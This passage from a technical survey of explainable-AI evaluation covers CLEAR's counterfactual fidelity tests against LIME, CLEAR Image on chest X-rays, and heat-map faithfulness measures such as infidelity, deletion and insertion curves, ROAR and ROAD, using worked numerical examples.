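In the regression equation, each unit of glucose adds 0.23 to the score. To bring the score from 0.72 down to the decision boundary at 0.5, glucose would have to fall by 0.22/0.23, or about 0.96, which takes it from 0.24 to −0.72. But the classifier still predicted diabetes at that point and changed its decision only after a fall of 1.32, so the equation underestimates the necessary fall by about a quarter. Its estimates for body mass index and age are also too small, which makes this patient's classification look easier to change than it is.

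CLEAR tests the equation by comparing its estimates of the flipping changes with those found in the first step. If the estimates are accurate even though the equation was not fitted to those changes, there is more reason to trust its predictions for other changes, such as a small fall in both glucose and body mass index.

### The comparison with LIME

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five public datasets. They trained a support vector machine on the Iris flower data and neural networks on the other four. For each dataset, they explained 100 test cases and repeated the experiment 20 times with new artificial inputs. LIME does not estimate what change would flip a decision, so they solved its regression equations for the decision boundary. They calculated the percentage of estimates with a fidelity error below 0.25, excluding any flip that would take a feature outside its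 range in the training data.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with the actual flips added to the regression data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris (flowers) | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit (defaults) | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

White and d'Avila Garcez report an average gain of over 40%, which matches the difference in percentage points between CLEAR's average of 62.0% and LIME's 20.4%. The last column is higher still, but it is not a fair test, because that version of CLEAR added the actual flips to the regression data, with ten times the weight of an ordinary point, and then measured how well the equation reproduced them. Adding the flips may well improve the equation, but the errors no longer measure how well it predicts cases it hasn't seen.

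Even the middle column misses some mistakes, because its percentage covers only cases where the classifier's decision would actually flip. If the equation predicts that a lower age would change the decision, but no age would change it, the percentage leaves out that mistake.

LIME was not designed to estimate distances to a decision boundary, so it may be unfair to judge it on them. White and d'Avila Garcez anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who accepts Woodward's requirements for an explanation should also accept the measure. That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it does not show that LIME fails at its intended purpose of matching the classifier near the input.

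The two aims can conflict, as the earlier example of *f(x) = x²* shows. Suppose the input is at *x* = 1 and the decision changes when the score reaches 4, at *x* = 2. The tangent, 2*x* − 1, reaches 4 only at *x* = 2.5, so its fidelity error is 0.5 and it fails the test. The line 3*x* − 2 gets the flip exactly right. But at *x* = 1.1 the tangent is off by only 0.01 and the other line by 0.09. The tangent is the better guide to small changes, and the other line is better for finding the flip. (CLEAR could fit this function exactly, because it allows squares.)

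White and d'Avila Garcez tried to give LIME a good chance by increasing its artificial inputs to 15,000, allowing up to 14 features and trying several neighbourhood widths. CLEAR still did much better, even without its squares and products, so its more flexible equation does not explain the whole gap. Some of the gap comes from LIME's errors at the input being explained, where its score was off by 0.08 on average on the credit data. If the classifier gives 0.40 and LIME gives 0.48, LIME's equation is only 0.02 away from 0.5, when the true distance is 0.10. Even with the right slope, it would estimate the change needed to flip the decision at only a fifth of the correct size.

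White and d'Avila Garcez also report a finding that does not depend on decision boundaries. LIME's online tutorial includes a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on the Iris data. They recorded the scores that LIME's equations gave for this classifier, which LIME does not display. In about 20% of the explanations, these scores differed from the random forest's probabilities by more than 0.4. This seems a fairer criticism, since a local surrogate should be roughly right about the input it explains. But the result covers only one classifier on one dataset, and a random forest's score changes in jumps, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

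Other researchers' comparisons suggest that the best method depends on the classifier and the measure. *LEAFAGE* (2018) introduced a method that, like CLEAR, focuses on the nearest decision boundary, and compared it with LIME by measuring how well each local model separates the classes. LIME did significantly better in 11 of 18 settings with linear classifiers, while LEAFAGE did better in 5 of 18 with non-linear ones. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) tested LIME on image classifiers and found that its local fidelity fell as the neighbourhood grew wider. This is a problem for using LIME to find changes that would flip a decision, because the neighbourhood may have to be wide to reach the boundary.

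CLEAR's measure is useful even without the comparison, because it reveals errors that ordinary measures of fit miss. In one experiment on the income data, CLEAR's regressions had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and agreed with the classifier's decisions 98% of the time, but only 59% of the estimated flips had an error below 0.25. Lower errors tend to require longer equations. On the income data, CLEAR got 35% of the flips right with at most eight terms and 80% with 14 terms, but most people would find a 14-term equation hard to read.

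### Swapping parts of an image

CLEAR searches along one feature at a time, which does not suit images because a single pixel of an X-ray means little by itself. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) introduces CLEAR Image, an adaptation of the method. Its features are segments of the image, each either left in its original state or replaced.

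The replacements come from a contrast image. For a chest X-ray with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, this is a healthy version of the same X-ray. It comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to make images by trying to fool a second network, which learns to tell them from real ones. CLEAR Image swaps healthy segments into the original X-ray, trying every combination of up to four segments and some larger random ones, and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a logistic regression:

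score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n

Here *s*₁ is 1 if the first segment is unchanged and 0 if it has been replaced, and so on for the other segments. Each weight *w* is the importance of its segment, and *b* sets the score for an image with every segment replaced.

A set of swaps is a counterfactual if it changes the classification and every swap is necessary for that change. In one X-ray, CLEAR Image changed the classification to "healthy" by replacing segments 4, 9, 11 and 12. The regression predicted a pleural effusion score of 0.08 after these swaps, and the classifier gave 0.09, a fidelity error of 0.01.

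This error is a difference between two scores, whereas the 0.37 for glucose is a distance along a feature, so the two can't be compared. A segment can't be partly replaced, so there is no distance to measure. CLEAR treats yes-or-no features the same way. In an example from the 2021 paper on counterfactual instances, the classifier gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's status to "married" raised the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

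### When either region is enough

SHAP gave the same explanation for the earlier classifier that needed snow *or* pine trees and for the one that needed both, but the logistic regression in CLEAR Image can represent the difference. If *b* is −5 and each feature has a weight of 10, either feature alone gives *t* = 5 and a score of 0.99. If *b* is −15, one feature gives a score of 0.01 and both give 0.99. A plain weighted sum cannot describe the first case, because if each feature alone raised the score from 0 to 1, the two together would have to raise it to 2.

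Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Their standard example is a firing squad in which any one of the shots would have killed the prisoner. In an X-ray, each of two regions is enough by itself to make the classifier nearly certain of disease. Removing one region at a time hardly changes the score, so it may seem that neither region matters.

In one X-ray from White and colleagues, *b* was −4.9 and segment 9 had a weight of 11.7. Restoring only segment 9 in the healthy contrast image raises *t* to 6.8 and the predicted score to above 0.99. Restoring only segment 11 also raises the score above 0.99. By this criterion, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined.

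The 17% figure is somewhat uncertain because CLEAR Image identifies these cases from its regression equation. It measures its fidelity errors on counterfactuals, which are mostly diseased X-rays with a few healthy segments swapped in. Overdetermination concerns the opposite kind of image, a healthy X-ray with a single diseased segment. The equation could be accurate for one kind and wrong for the other. Running the classifier on each healthy image with the diseased segment restored would be an easy check.

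### Results on synthetic images and X-rays

White and colleagues tested CLEAR Image on 100 synthetic images and 95 chest X-rays. The synthetic images contained simple shapes, and an image counted as diseased if it had a square inside a large ellipse and also either a triangle or a thin-lined small ellipse. In one example, the regression recovered this rule, requiring the segment with the square and at least one of the other two features. This is good evidence for the equation's form, but the rule determines the labels, and the classifier might have learned something slightly different.

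The researchers found low fidelity errors on both sets of images. However, they had included the counterfactuals in the regression and given them a high weight (200 for the X-rays), so the errors are measured on points the equation was fitted to match, as in the last column of the CLEAR table. To find out whether the equation predicts anything new, one would have to hold back some combinations of swaps and test it on those.

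White and colleagues used a "pointing game" to compare CLEAR Image with Grad-CAM, LIME and Extremal Perturbations, because those three methods do not provide fidelity scores. They divided each image into 49 squares and went through them from the most to the least highlighted until they had found every target. In the X-rays, the targets were regions a doctor had marked. The score was the share of squares visited that contained a target. CLEAR Image did better than the other methods by an average of 31% on the synthetic images and 27% on the X-rays. The game tests localisation, so the X-ray result shows agreement with the doctor, but not necessarily with the classifier.

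CLEAR Image also had an advantage in this game. The GAN tended to alter the whole X-ray, so the researchers kept only its changes to the lungs. As a result, CLEAR Image could never highlight anything outside the lungs, while the other methods could. If a classifier relied on the edge of the image, as some of the COVID-19 systems did, CLEAR Image could not show it. The fidelity errors might not reveal the problem either, since the equation could still predict the effect of every swap inside the lungs. Checking the score after replacing all the segments is a partial safeguard, because if the score stays high, something outside the segments must be keeping it high.

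### How much depends on the contrast image

The generated contrast image affects both how CLEAR Image divides the X-ray into segments and what it replaces each segment with. Differences between the original and contrast images do not reliably show what the classifier uses. In one X-ray, the largest differences formed four segments, but two proved irrelevant when CLEAR Image replaced them. The method therefore adds segments from areas where the images differ less, and uses the classifier's scores to determine which segments matter.

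Any X-ray also has more than one healthy version. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) notes that generating a counterfactual image is a one-to-many problem, so one has to be picked at random. A fidelity error of 0.01 applies to one contrast image and one way of dividing it. Another contrast image might give different weights with an equally small error. Researchers could repeat the explanation with several contrast images and report how much the weights vary.

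Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because this explains one black box with another. If a generated image changes the classification, it is hard to know how much of the change reflects the classifier and how much reflects the way the generator represents a diseased brain. The objection applies only partly to CLEAR Image, because the classifier did give 0.09 with the healthy segments in place, however they were produced. But this doesn't clearly show that the original segments matter in general, and not just in comparison with these replacements.

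Kelly and colleagues' own method needs no generator. It starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased, for which it has already computed a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. It then shifts the pixel values in a small rectangle of the healthy image step by step towards the values in that set until the classification changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. In tests on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generators did. The published algorithm includes an optional smoothing step after the classification has changed, so it would be sensible to run the classifier again on the smoothed image.

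The altered image may not look like any real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and an audit should reveal when a small, medically meaningless edit changes the decision from "healthy" to "diseased". But their method has no equation for predicting the effect of other edits, so there is no fidelity error to calculate. Much like Mr Jones, a clinician learns one change that would have altered the decision, but not what a slightly different change would have done.

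## How is a heat map tested against the classifier?

Unlike a counterfactual, a heat map makes no definite prediction, so researchers have to choose how to read it before they can test it. They can take it to mean that the score depends on the marked parts or that the marked parts are enough, the two readings mentioned earlier. They can also take each importance value as a prediction of how far the score would fall without that part.

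Shanklin and colleagues group eight published measures by the reading of the heat map that each relies on, and this section follows a similar grouping. For each measure, the researcher perturbs the input, runs the classifier again and compares the new score with the one expected under that reading. The result also depends on the value that replaces the removed part, but the example below assumes that removal has no side effects.

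### A scan with two spots

Suppose a scan is divided into four equal quarters. Quarters A and B each contain a bright spot, while C and D contain ordinary tissue. The classifier gives "disease" a score of 0.9 if at least one spot is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing only A or only B leaves the score at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.1. Removing C or D never changes the score.

This is the "snow or pine trees" classifier again. White and colleagues found the same pattern in 17% of their X-rays. Even someone who knows exactly how the classifier behaves would find it hard to draw the right heat map. SHAP splits the difference of 0.8 equally between A and B, giving each 0.4. Occlusion, which removes one part at a time, gives every quarter zero. A third map might give A the whole 0.8 and B nothing.

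### Values that predict changes in the score

The most demanding reading treats the importance values as numerical predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure of how wrong these predictions are:

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

φ is the list of importance values, and *I* is a change to the input. *I*·φ multiplies the change in each part by that part's importance value and adds the results to give the predicted drop in the score. The actual drop is *f(x)* − *f(x − I)*, and E is the average over the changes the researcher chooses. A lower result is better, and zero means that the map predicts every drop exactly.

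If each quarter of the scan counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, the predicted drop is just the sum of the removed quarters' values. For SHAP's map and three equally weighted removals, the calculation is:

| Removed | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The infidelity is the average, 0.32/3, or about 0.107. An empty map and the map that gives A the whole 0.8 both have an infidelity of 0.213.

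No heat map can reach zero here, because two values that are each zero can't add up to 0.8. Yeh and colleagues derived a formula for the best possible map, which Sarpong and Commey write as

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is an ordinary least-squares fit of the drops to the changes. It gives each of the two spots a value of 0.267, with an infidelity of about 0.071, so SHAP's 0.107 is closer to the best achievable result than it looks. Yet the best map predicts drops of 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533, which are wrong for all three removals, while SHAP's map is exactly right about one. If studies reported the lowest possible infidelity alongside the measured one, readers could tell whether the method is at fault or whether no set of additive values could have done better.

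The best map depends on what the researcher removes. If the researcher always removes both spots together, any two values that add up to 0.8 are perfect, but if the researcher removes only one spot at a time, the empty map from occlusion is perfect. As in Han and colleagues' tests on life expectancy, the choice of perturbation can determine in advance which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues show that gradients, occlusion and SHAP's values are each optimal for some choice. For images, they suggest removing square patches, because scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours and removing them takes away little information.

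Infidelity also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying every score and every importance value by ten multiplies infidelity by a hundred. This makes it risky to compare infidelity between different classifiers, or between the probabilities and the raw outputs of the same one.

A correlation avoids this problem. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as

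corr over S of ( Σ φ_i for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

*S* is a set of parts, and all the sets have the same size. The measure is high when removing the sets with the largest total importance causes the largest drops, and its maximum is 1. An image with 50 regions has over ten billion sets of ten, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) give the same definition in *Rethinking Robustness* and call the measure a popular way to measure fidelity.

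The scan has six pairs of quarters, and only removing A and B together changes the score. SHAP's map has a correlation of 0.77, the highest possible for any map, and the map that marks only A has 0.45. If each set contained just one quarter, no removal would change the score and the correlation would be undefined. A variant by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues removes one region at a time, so it would fail on this scan.

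Some errors that raise infidelity don't affect a correlation. Multiplying every importance value by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. This matters for RISE, a method introduced in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). It hides random parts of an image many times and gives each part the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. If each quarter of the scan has an even chance of staying visible, A and B get 0.9 and C and D get 0.7. The correlation is again 0.77, but the infidelity over the three removals in the table is 0.873, about four times that of an empty map. RISE's values are meant as average scores, not predicted drops, so this high infidelity doesn't show that they misrepresent the classifier.

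Yeh and colleagues also define a measure called max-sensitivity:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. Studies often report it next to infidelity, but it measures stability, so a map that never changes gets a perfect score whatever the classifier does. A change in the map may also be justified. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, adding barely visible noise to an image changed the classification of about half the copies, and a faithful map could well change too. They propose comparing maps only for inputs that are similar and get similar scores from the classifier.

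### A score that depends on the marked parts

Users expect the brightest parts of a heat map to matter most to the classifier, even though many heat maps are not meant to give exact amounts. One can test this by removing parts of the input, from brightest to dimmest on the map, and tracking the classifier's score. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) traces the idea to Bach and colleagues, who changed one pixel at a time. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended it to small regions. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test its best-known form, the deletion curve.

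To draw a deletion curve for the scan, we rank the quarters by importance, remove them one after another and run the classifier after each removal. The table shows the scores for two rankings, one with both spots first and the other with A first and B last.

| Share removed | Score, order A, B, C, D | Score, order A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
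| 75% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The result is the area under the curve, and lower is better because a good ranking makes the score fall early. To calculate it, we average the scores before and after each step, multiply by the step's width of 0.25, and add the results. If the heat map ranks both spots first, the area is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.40. If it ranks B last, the area is 0.80, the worst possible result for this scan.

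Samek and colleagues measure the area *over* the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0 to L

*x*⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* removals, and the result is averaged over all the images in the test. A higher AOPC is better. The two rankings of the scan have AOPCs of 0.48 and 0.16. AOPC gives almost the same information as the deletion area, since both depend on the average score left after the removals.

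Samek and colleagues divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the most important squares with random colours. They did this ten times for 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. Members of the team had developed that method, although the test doesn't build in any of its assumptions. Rieger and colleagues later proposed IROF. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, it modifies the procedure by using superpixels, which are irregular regions that follow the contours in the image. As with AOPC, a faster fall in the score is better.

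These curves also depend on where they end. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) says that studies typically go through all the pixels, but some use only 3.6%, 30% or 50%. If we stopped after a quarter of the scan, every ranking would look equally bad, because no single removal changes the score. Stopping early makes sense when only the brightest parts of a map matter, but it can hide the effect of evidence that appears in several places.

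For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a simpler measure that needs only one removal. They call the selected words the rationale, and define

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

Higher comprehensiveness is better. A negative value means that the classifier became more confident without the words that supposedly explain its decision. If the rationale for the scan is A alone, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as for a patch of ordinary tissue. If the rationale is A and B together, comprehensiveness is 0.8.

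Agarwal and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2022, the prediction gap on important features. It adds random noise to the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and averages the size of the change in the score. A larger gap is better, whether the score rises or falls. Shanklin and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and AOPC improve only when the score falls. A heat map that gave a top rank to a feature counting strongly against the diagnosis would therefore do well on the prediction gap and badly on the other two measures.

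### Marked parts that are enough

One can also keep the marked parts and remove everything else. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = f(x) − f(rationale alone)

Lower is better, because a good rationale should preserve the score. The result can fall below zero if the discarded words were holding the score down. (Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency, described earlier, is a different measure.)

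For the two-spot scan, spot A alone keeps the score at 0.9, so its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a perfect result. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a very poor result. Both are correct because spot A is enough for this classifier to diagnose disease, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. A doctor who saw the map would be wrong to conclude that the classifier would have called the patient healthy without spot A.

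If the classifier needed *both* spots for a score of 0.9, the results would be reversed. Removing A would lower the score to 0.1, so A alone would have the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.8. But keeping only A would also give 0.1, so its sufficiency would be 0.8, the worst possible.

Marking the whole scan gives perfect results on both measures for either classifier but explains nothing, so the size of the rationale must be fixed in advance. DeYoung and colleagues turn importance values into a rationale by selecting the top-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in the same dataset. They also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the score doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

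The insertion curve is the corresponding test for a ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore its pixels from the most to the least important. A larger area under the curve is better. For the scan, we can start with all four quarters removed. Restoring A raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, where it stays, so the area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.80. When A is restored first, B's place in the ranking doesn't affect the area.

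The next table compares a map that gives 0.4 to each spot with one that gives 0.8 to A alone. The second map leaves B, C and D tied at zero, and the table breaks the tie by placing B last.

| Measure | Better | A and B marked | Only A marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, three removals | Lower | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| Faithfulness correlation, pairs | Higher | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.40 | 0.80 |
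| AOPC | Higher | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.8 | 0 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 0 | 0 |

The two maps get the same insertion and sufficiency scores. The order of tied parts also affects the deletion score. If B came straight after A, the second map's deletion area would be 0.40 instead of 0.80. Maps that give many parts a value of zero therefore need a stated rule for ordering those parts.

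Some researchers prefer deletion to insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that a deletion curve starts at the real image and at first stays close to it, while an insertion curve starts at an artificial image far from any image of interest. It also reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain why RISE does well on insertion. The paper's own method did best on deletion, so a preference for deletion also favors that method. Even with realistic images, deletion does not test whether the marked parts are enough.

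To measure their prediction gap on unimportant features, Agarwal and colleagues leave the top-ranked features alone, add noise to the rest and record how far the score moves in either direction. A smaller gap is better. This test is milder than insertion because it alters the lower-ranked features without removing them.

### Retraining without the marked parts

All these measures have a common difficulty. A scan with holes in it may be an out-of-distribution input, and the score may fall because the scan looks strange, whether or not the missing part was important. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with this. Sarpong and Commey describe the procedure:

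1. Use the explanation method to rank the parts of each input, and mask the top *k* percent.
2. Train a new model on the masked data.
3. Train another model on data with a random *k* percent masked.
4. Compare the two models' accuracy on test data.

If the method has found the important parts, accuracy should fall much further than it does with random masks. A companion test, keep-and-retrain, keeps only the top *k* percent, which should be enough for the new model to learn from if the method is good. Because the new models are trained on masked inputs, the masks should no longer confuse them. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests.

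However, the new model is not the classifier that the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a different classifier uses only spot A, although every diseased scan in its training data has both spots. A map that marks only A is then completely faithful. But when ROAR masks A in every scan, the new model learns to recognise the disease from B, so its accuracy hardly falls and ROAR gives the map a poor score. A map that marked both spots would score very well, because masking them removes all signs of the disease, even though the original classifier never uses B.

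ROAR therefore mainly tests whether a method finds the information in the data that *some* model could use. A researcher looking for signs of a disease across the brain may want to know just that, but a ROAR result is weak evidence about what a particular classifier uses. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one.

The test also takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten methods at five masking levels requires training 50 new models, plus five for the random masks, and more if one wants to average out random variation between training runs. The result describes a method's performance over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map for one patient is faithful.

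### Why a random ranking is needed

Deletion and insertion areas mean little until one knows what a random ranking would get on the same classifier and the same images. For the two-spot scan, the best possible deletion area is 0.40, and the average over all 24 ways to order the quarters is 0.67. The average insertion area is also 0.67, so a result that might look respectable is no better than chance. For the classifier that needs both spots, a random order has an average deletion area of 0.33, because the score falls as soon as either spot disappears. A random map of that classifier would therefore appear more faithful than a perfect map of the original one.

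Samek and colleagues included such a baseline from the start. They tested sensitivity maps, which use the gradient of the score, on two collections of scenes with the same classifier. The maps did better than a random order, at least at first, on the collection that the classifier's training images came from, but worse on the other. The researchers suggest that the gradients were unreliable there because the images were unlike those in training. All the methods also had a smaller lead over random on scenes than on photographs of objects, which the researchers explain by noting that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. Even a very good ranking can't do much better than a random one on such a picture.

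DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each of their seven text datasets. One of these, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows the results for the BoolQ classifier, averaged over the five rationale lengths.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.010 | 0.022 |
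| Gradients | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| LIME | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that determine how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text. Their sufficiency of 0.022 is close to the ideal of zero, but random words did better. This classifier performed poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences from random tend to be small for poor classifiers. But attention also did worse than random on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the classifier had an F1 score of 0.96. Attention had a sufficiency of 0.583 there, compared with 0.487 for random words. LIME did better than random on both measures on that dataset, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 against 0.081 and a sufficiency of 0.389 against 0.487.

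Established methods for images can also score below a random ranking. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports four sets of insertion scores on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. In one set, a random ranking scored 0.233, while gradient × input scored 0.194 and occlusion 0.154. Both methods did worse than random in three of the four sets. RISE scored 0.546, so the test can clearly distinguish some methods from chance. A table of only the gradient × input and occlusion scores would have put gradient × input first without showing that it did worse than random.

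The random ranking has to be a fair baseline. Yeh and colleagues noted that removing single pixels at random takes away little information. Almost any heat map that marks a solid region will therefore beat such a ranking on deletion. Samek and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the order of the same 9-by-9 squares they used for the heat maps.

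## What goes wrong when parts of an input are removed?

Every pixel in an image needs a value, so a researcher who removes part of the image has to fill the gap with black, an average colour or a blurred copy. The classifier reacts to the filling as well as to the loss of what was there. The two-spot scan example left out this effect by treating the removal of a quarter as only taking away what was in it.

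### Damage or missing evidence

Suppose that blacking out quarter C, which contains only ordinary tissue, lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. The classifier may have used something in C, or it may have reacted to the black square itself, which makes the scan an out-of-distribution input. The fall is the same either way, so a deletion test would count it in favor of any heat map that marked C.

Removing part of an input can also raise the classifier's score. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied classifiers that label land use in images taken from above. One classifier's score for agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99 when they blacked out a patch of the farmland in a scene. Black is an especially odd choice for such images because it sets pixels to zero, which has no physical meaning in a thermal band, and some near-infrared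 radiation is always present.

This confound can reverse a ranking of explanations. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that a plain removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

### Masks that give the class away

ROAR trains a new model on masked images, so masked inputs are no longer unlike its training data. But Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the mask itself can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so ROAR blacks out an area on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new model can then use the position of the black area to predict the class. Its accuracy stays high, so the heat map scores poorly even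 though it marked the right area.

Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here *C* is the class, *M* is the mask and *x′* is the image after filling. The left side is the information about the class that a new model could learn from the filled image. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask adds once the filled image is known.

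In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels add no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1. If the filling is black, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the new model still gets the whole bit. If the filling hides the mask perfectly, the third term is 1 and the new model gets no information about the class, which is the correct result.

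The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The leak is mainly a problem for tests that retrain the classifier, because a fixed classifier has not been trained to predict classes from masks.

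### Evidence that survives removal

Neighbouring pixels contain much of the information in a removed pixel, so Yeh and colleagues suggested removing square patches. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89. A heat map that marks scattered pixels can therefore score badly on a deletion test even if the classifier uses exactly those pixels.

Images of land have the same problem on a larger scale, since one part of a field looks much like another. In one scene from Klotz and colleagues, the score for agricultural land was still 0.98 after they removed the most important 10% of the pixels, and 0.64 after they removed half. Correlation measures are unstable when the score hardly moves, because they ignore the size of the changes. Falls of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 count as much as falls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so tiny accidental differences decide the result.

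Klotz and colleagues tested how dependable the measures were by disturbing the input or the network. A dependable measure should change little after a slight disturbance and clearly after a severe one. On a scale where 1 is ideal, a correlation measure averaged 0.56 and IROF, which removes whole segments, averaged 0.60. On one dataset, replacing segments with the average colour instead of black raised IROF's score only from 0.61 to 0.64. Removing the *least* important segments first raised it further, to 0.75. These scores only describe consistency, so a measure with a high score could still be wrong.

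### Replacement values that change the winner

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, score several methods on the image classifier ConvNeXt by the insertion area minus the deletion area, where higher is better.

| Replacement value | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 |
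| Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.253 | 0.332 |

RISE scores better than integrated gradients whenever both curves use the same replacement value. Integrated gradients scores better in the last row, which shows the usual combination in published studies.

### Filling the gap less visibly

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of the eight around it, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 60 and the diagonal ones 30, the missing pixel gets 40 + 10 = 50. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

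They compared eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, ranking them once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. One smoothed version of integrated gradients was the best of four variants in one order and the worst in the other. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also made much less difference to the rankings, so they dropped it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

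Better agreement between two tests is encouraging, but both tests could still be wrong. The filling also relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, so it can put back some of the evidence the test was supposed to remove. In a large hole it produces a smooth patch, which may differ from the classifier's training images as much as a grey patch does.

A generative model could fill large holes more realistically. Rong and colleagues considered using one but preferred their own method for the main tests because it needs no extra training. A generator that has learned that wolves stand in snow may also put the snow back around a wolf, so the score will stay high even though the classifier depends on the snow. Kelly and colleagues' objection to generated counterfactuals also covers this risk.

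### Preparing the classifier for gaps

Instead of making the gaps look natural, one can make the classifier used to them. F-Fidelity does this in three steps:

1. It continues training the classifier on images with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the image. Because the masks are random, their shape reveals nothing about the class.
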